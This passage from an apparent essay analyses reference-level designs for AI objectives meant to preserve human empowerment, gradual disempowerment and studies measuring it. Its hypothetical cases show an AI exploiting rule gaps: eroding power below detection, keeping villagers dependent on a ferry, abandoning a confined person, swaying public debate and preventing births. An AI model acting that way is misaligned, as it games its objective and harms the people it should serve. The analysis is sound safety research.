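Resetting the level each year protects recent gains but tolerates slow erosion. If the AI may take 1% a year, then after n years people have

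E(n) = E(0) × 0.99ⁿ

which is about 61% of what they started with after 50 years and 37% after 100. The unit matters a great deal. Someone with 1,024 options who loses 1% of her *options* every year has about 375 left after a century. If she loses 1% of her *bits* every year, she goes from 10 bits to 3.7, which is about 13 options. The designer doesn't have to intend any tolerance for this to happen. If nobody can detect a loss smaller than 1%, the AI can cause one every year without breaching the rule in any way that people could prove.

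If the rules allow no drop in people's power and bad luck never causes one, a reference level that resets to the present is the same as one that only rises. But after a loss, the level that only rises stays where it was, so the AI has to restore what people lost, while the resetting level drops and the loss becomes permanent.

The combined design in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* is a more careful kind of reset. It lets an AI act only if people's long-term power would be worth at least as much as their present power continued forever. The comparison covers the whole future, so the rule forbids a steady decline that the AI can foresee. But it doesn't hold the AI to its earlier forecasts. Suppose the AI has confined the woman with the shop to her house while it rebuilds her street, as the rule can permit. Her present power is now 0 bits, so the rule requires only that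 she get no less than 0. If a new user then gives the AI a more urgent task, it may abandon the street and leave her confined.

A level that only rises would prevent this, but it is sensitive to measurement errors. Suppose people's power stays constant for a century, and each year's estimate of it has a random error, typically of 0.1 bits. The highest of the 100 estimates will be about 0.25 bits too high on average. That estimate becomes the minimum, so people appear to be below it in almost every later year.

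The rising level also prevents people from giving things up together, much as an AI that maximizes empowerment resists a person's commitments. A town may want to close an airport to reduce noise, and a country may want to sign a treaty that rules out certain weapons. The designer could exempt losses that people choose, but that exemption would also let people hand over most of their influence one decision at a time.

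### How people could lose influence gradually

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose its influence without any AI seizing power. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well at present, partly because people vote and choose what to buy and, less visibly, because these systems depend on people. Wages have made up about 60% of the US economy for over a century. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and even a dictator needs guards who will follow orders.

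If AI does this work better and more cheaply, a company that keeps people in charge will lose business to one that doesn't. As wages fall, people have less money to spend, and so less influence over what companies produce. A state that gets its revenue from taxing AI companies has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them, as is already true of some governments that live on oil revenue. Attempts to correct one system can weaken another. For example, if the state supports people who have lost their wages, it gains economic leverage over them just as it stops depending on their taxes.

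This is an argument about incentives, and nobody has measured such a process from beginning to end. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes this scenario and a similar one, noting that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

If Kulveit and colleagues are right, a minimum that applies to each AI system separately would not prevent the loss. A thousand systems could each reduce people's empowerment by 0.01 bits, only 0.1% of an initial 10 bits, and together eliminate all of it. Comparing each system with inaction can miss the loss entirely. Suppose a company's AI takes over a worker's job that a rival's AI would otherwise have taken. She would have lost the job anyway, so neither AI has made her worse off than if it had done nothing.

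People could also lose influence while their own options increase, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. Suppose people control 60 of the 100 units of resources in an economy, and later control 120 of 10,000. Their resources have doubled, which would satisfy a minimum based on what they can buy, but their share has fallen from 60% to 1.2%. They may be unable to outbid AI-run businesses for land or energy, so even the absolute gain may not last.

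In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales distinguishes a person's loss of the capacity to build a good life from humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilization. Measuring each person's power separately can miss the second kind of loss. Suppose a woman votes in an election between two parties, and a million other voters each decide by tossing a coin. Her vote raises her party's chance of winning from 50% to about 50.04%. If an AI replaced the election with a coin toss, she would lose only about 0.002 bits on the human power metric, with its reliability parameter set to 2. If her total power is 10 bits, that is a 0.02% loss, well within a 1% tolerance.

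The electorate as a whole would lose much more. Acting together, the voters can choose either party with certainty, which gives them 1 bit of power. The coin toss would reduce this to −1 bit on the same metric. *A Fair Objective* mentions in a footnote that one could measure what groups can achieve together, but bases its own total on individuals. A reference level for a whole society would need such a collective measure.

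### Dependence on the AI

An AI can raise people's power in a way that lasts without the AI, or in a way that requires the AI to keep working. In another invented example, villagers can't reach the town across a river. An AI can build a bridge on the first day or run a ferry every day. Either would add 1 bit to the villagers' power for as long as it was available.

Suppose the AI earns credit each day for the difference between the villagers' power and what it would have been if the AI had done nothing that day. Building the bridge earns the AI 1 on the first day and nothing after that, because the bridge would still be standing if the AI did nothing. Running the ferry earns the AI 1 every day because the villagers couldn't cross without it. Over ten days, the AI earns 10 from the ferry and 1 from the bridge, so it has a reason to keep the villagers dependent.

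A shortfall penalty against the same reference doesn't reward the AI for running the ferry, but it lets the AI stop the service at any time. The reference level is calculated as if the AI does nothing, so there is no shortfall on the day it stops, even if the villagers have sold their fishing boats because the ferry brought cheaper fish from the town. Destroying the bridge, however, would incur a penalty of 1 bit.

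Crediting each action with all its later effects would remove the first problem, because building the bridge would then earn 10 over the ten days, the same as running the ferry. The AI could still stop the ferry freely. If the reference level had risen with the ferry, the AI would have to keep the ferry running or build a bridge to replace it.

Heitzig and Potham's remedy for dependence was to have the AI plan as if it might fail. If the assumed chance of permanent failure is 10% a day, starting after the first day, the ferry provides an expected 6.5 bit-days over the ten days and the bridge provides 10. An AI that maximizes the villagers' total power would therefore choose the bridge. But the remedy doesn't correct the daily credit against inaction, because the ferry would still earn more than the bridge, an expected 6.5 compared with 1.

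If the AI also assumed that it might become corrupted and start to minimize people's power, it would have a reason not to build a bridge with a gate that only the AI could open. *A Fair Objective* doesn't test either assumption or specify how likely the AI should assume failure to be.

### A threshold set directly

A threshold can be defined by what people are able to do and be, rather than by a number of bits. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities, including bodily health, practical reason, play, and control over one's political and material environment. She argues that a just society owes every person at least a threshold level of each, and that having more of one can't make up for too little of another. By this standard, an AI couldn't make up for ruining someone's health by giving her many new kinds of entertainment.

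Such a list doesn't require anyone to choose a date or simulate a world without the AI. It also leaves people free to give things up. Someone who has food and chooses to fast still has the capability to be well nourished, and a town can close its airport if everyone stays above the thresholds.

A threshold can also adapt as society changes if it describes what people should be able to do instead of what they should own. The economist Amartya Sen has used an example from Adam Smith, who observed that a labourer in much of eighteenth-century Europe needed a linen shirt to appear in public without shame. That ability can stay on a list for centuries, although what it requires will change. Similarly, an AI that had to preserve people's ability to look for work might have had to protect the local newspaper in 1950 and an internet connection today.

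But someone has to write the list, and Sen, who originated the capability approach that Nussbaum builds on, has declined to fix one. He accepts that people may need a list for a particular purpose, but he objects to a single, final list that theorists draw up without public discussion, because discussion can change what people think matters. Nussbaum states her items in general terms so that each country can specify them, and she treats the list as open to revision, which narrows their disagreement.

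For an AI, their disagreement is about who can change its instructions. If nobody can revise the list, the AI will keep enforcing today's view of a decent life after people have come to reject it. If public discussion can revise the list, the AI may have a reason to influence that discussion when a threshold is hard to meet. A designer could make debating and revising the list one of the protected capabilities, but the AI would then have to recognize when its own influence had undermined the debate.

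*A Fair Objective* points out that fundamental capabilities are difficult to list, and its own design relies as little as possible on the AI's understanding of human concepts. An AI could, for example, read "control over one's political environment" as the right to vote and uphold that right perfectly. Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which people still vote, but politicians rely on AI systems to tell them which laws to pass and how to interpret existing ones. The threshold would protect people's influence only if someone also checked whether votes changed what the government did.

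Thresholds share the main weakness of a fixed level, because they don't protect anything above them. If the threshold for education were the ability to read and do arithmetic, an AI could close every university without breaching it.

### What can researchers measure now?

All of these rules require someone to tell when people's power has fallen. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often have no external reference point for how well a society's institutions serve people. They propose tracking indicators such as AI's share of the economy, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, the share of popular media that people create, and the complexity of legislation. These figures would show a trend, but not how much human influence is enough. Laws can also become more complex for reasons unrelated to AI.

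*Who's in Charge?* already provides some direct evidence from individual conversations, having analysed 1.5 million of them with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. It defines a person as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments aren't authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values, regardless of how many options she has. By this definition, a prisoner with few options can be empowered within his situation, and a deceived millionaire can be disempowered.

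Another AI model rated 0.076% of the conversations, or about 1 in 1,300, as having severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. At that rate, an assistant that had 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 like this. The researchers also looked for signs that harm had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message that the AI had written. They found actual distortion of beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of actions in 0.018%. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three kinds of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

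The rates of actual harm are probably too low. The researchers saw each conversation separately, so they missed anyone who regretted a decision later and didn't return to say so. A person who never realizes that the assistant has misled her would also express no regret. The ratings are approximate. Over 95% were within one level of a human's rating, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale. The results cover one company's product, and some of the researchers worked for that company.

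The study also examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common over that period, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but the study could not identify the cause. Users may have come to trust the assistant with more personal problems, or the mix of people who submit ratings may have changed. No comparable figure exists for the advice people used to get from friends, horoscopes or search engines, so the data can't show whether AI has left people worse informed than they would have been without it.

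The study is more useful for judging whether a designer can safely exempt losses of control that people choose. Users who let the AI make moral judgments for them had nearly always asked it to, and many who let it write personal messages accepted the text unchanged. Some later said they should have trusted their own intuition. So a person's request is weak evidence that she would endorse the loss of control on reflection, although the study doesn't show how often users were glad they had asked.

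Its definition would miss some kinds of dependence. The researchers don't count it as disempowerment when people who have satellite navigation lose the ability to navigate by the stars, because they can still act on their values. By the same reasoning, villagers who sell their boats and rely on the AI's ferry aren't disempowered while the ferry runs. Anyone who wanted to detect the risk of that dependence would have to ask what the villagers could do if the ferry stopped.

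### What would a maximizer do over a century?

An AI that maximizes human power has advantages over one that uses a fixed or resetting reference level, because it has no level that can become outdated. In the town, it would have no reason to take people back to 8 bits in 2060 merely because they had 8 in 2030. It would count the end of the ferry as a loss, and it would resist a decline of 1% a year if it could find a better plan.

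But over a century, the AI's plans would lead to different societies with different people in them, which it would have to rank by one number. Kulveit and colleagues note that many Indigenous peoples in North America have better means of making and sharing their art than ever before, but are marginal within the states where they live. A single total could go up because of the new tools even if those peoples cared more about the influence they had lost.

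The formula for totaling people's power also determines how large a population the AI would prefer. Suppose one plan leads to 1,000 people with 10 bits of power each and another to 2,000 people with 9 bits each. An AI that maximized the sum would choose the second plan, which gives 18,000 bits rather than 10,000. An AI that maximized Heitzig and Potham's aggregate P, with its inequality parameter set to 1, would choose the first, because P is about 0.03 under that plan and −1.97 under the second.

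Adding a person lowers P unless that person has unlimited power, in which case P is unchanged by design. An AI that could influence the birth rate would therefore have a reason to reduce it, even if every child would have a good life. A death can also raise P. If two people have 3 bits each, P is 2. If one dies and the AI stops counting her, P rises to 3. If the AI keeps counting her at 0 bits, P falls to about −0.2, which removes the incentive to let her die but not the incentive to prevent births. The paper models a fixed set of people and acknowledges that problems of population ethics are likely to arise in very large settings.

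It also warns that deciding who counts as human is difficult. If people could upload their minds to computers, as Cannell expects, an AI that maximized the sum could raise it by making a million copies of one powerful person. If the copies didn't count, someone who uploaded her mind would disappear from the sum. An AI might also alter people so that they could attain more goals, which would raise the sum even if their earlier selves would have hated the change.

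These questions also apply to relative objectives. A minimum for every living person doesn't determine how many people there should be, and an AI that can't bring a newborn up to the minimum could prevent the birth to avoid breaching it.
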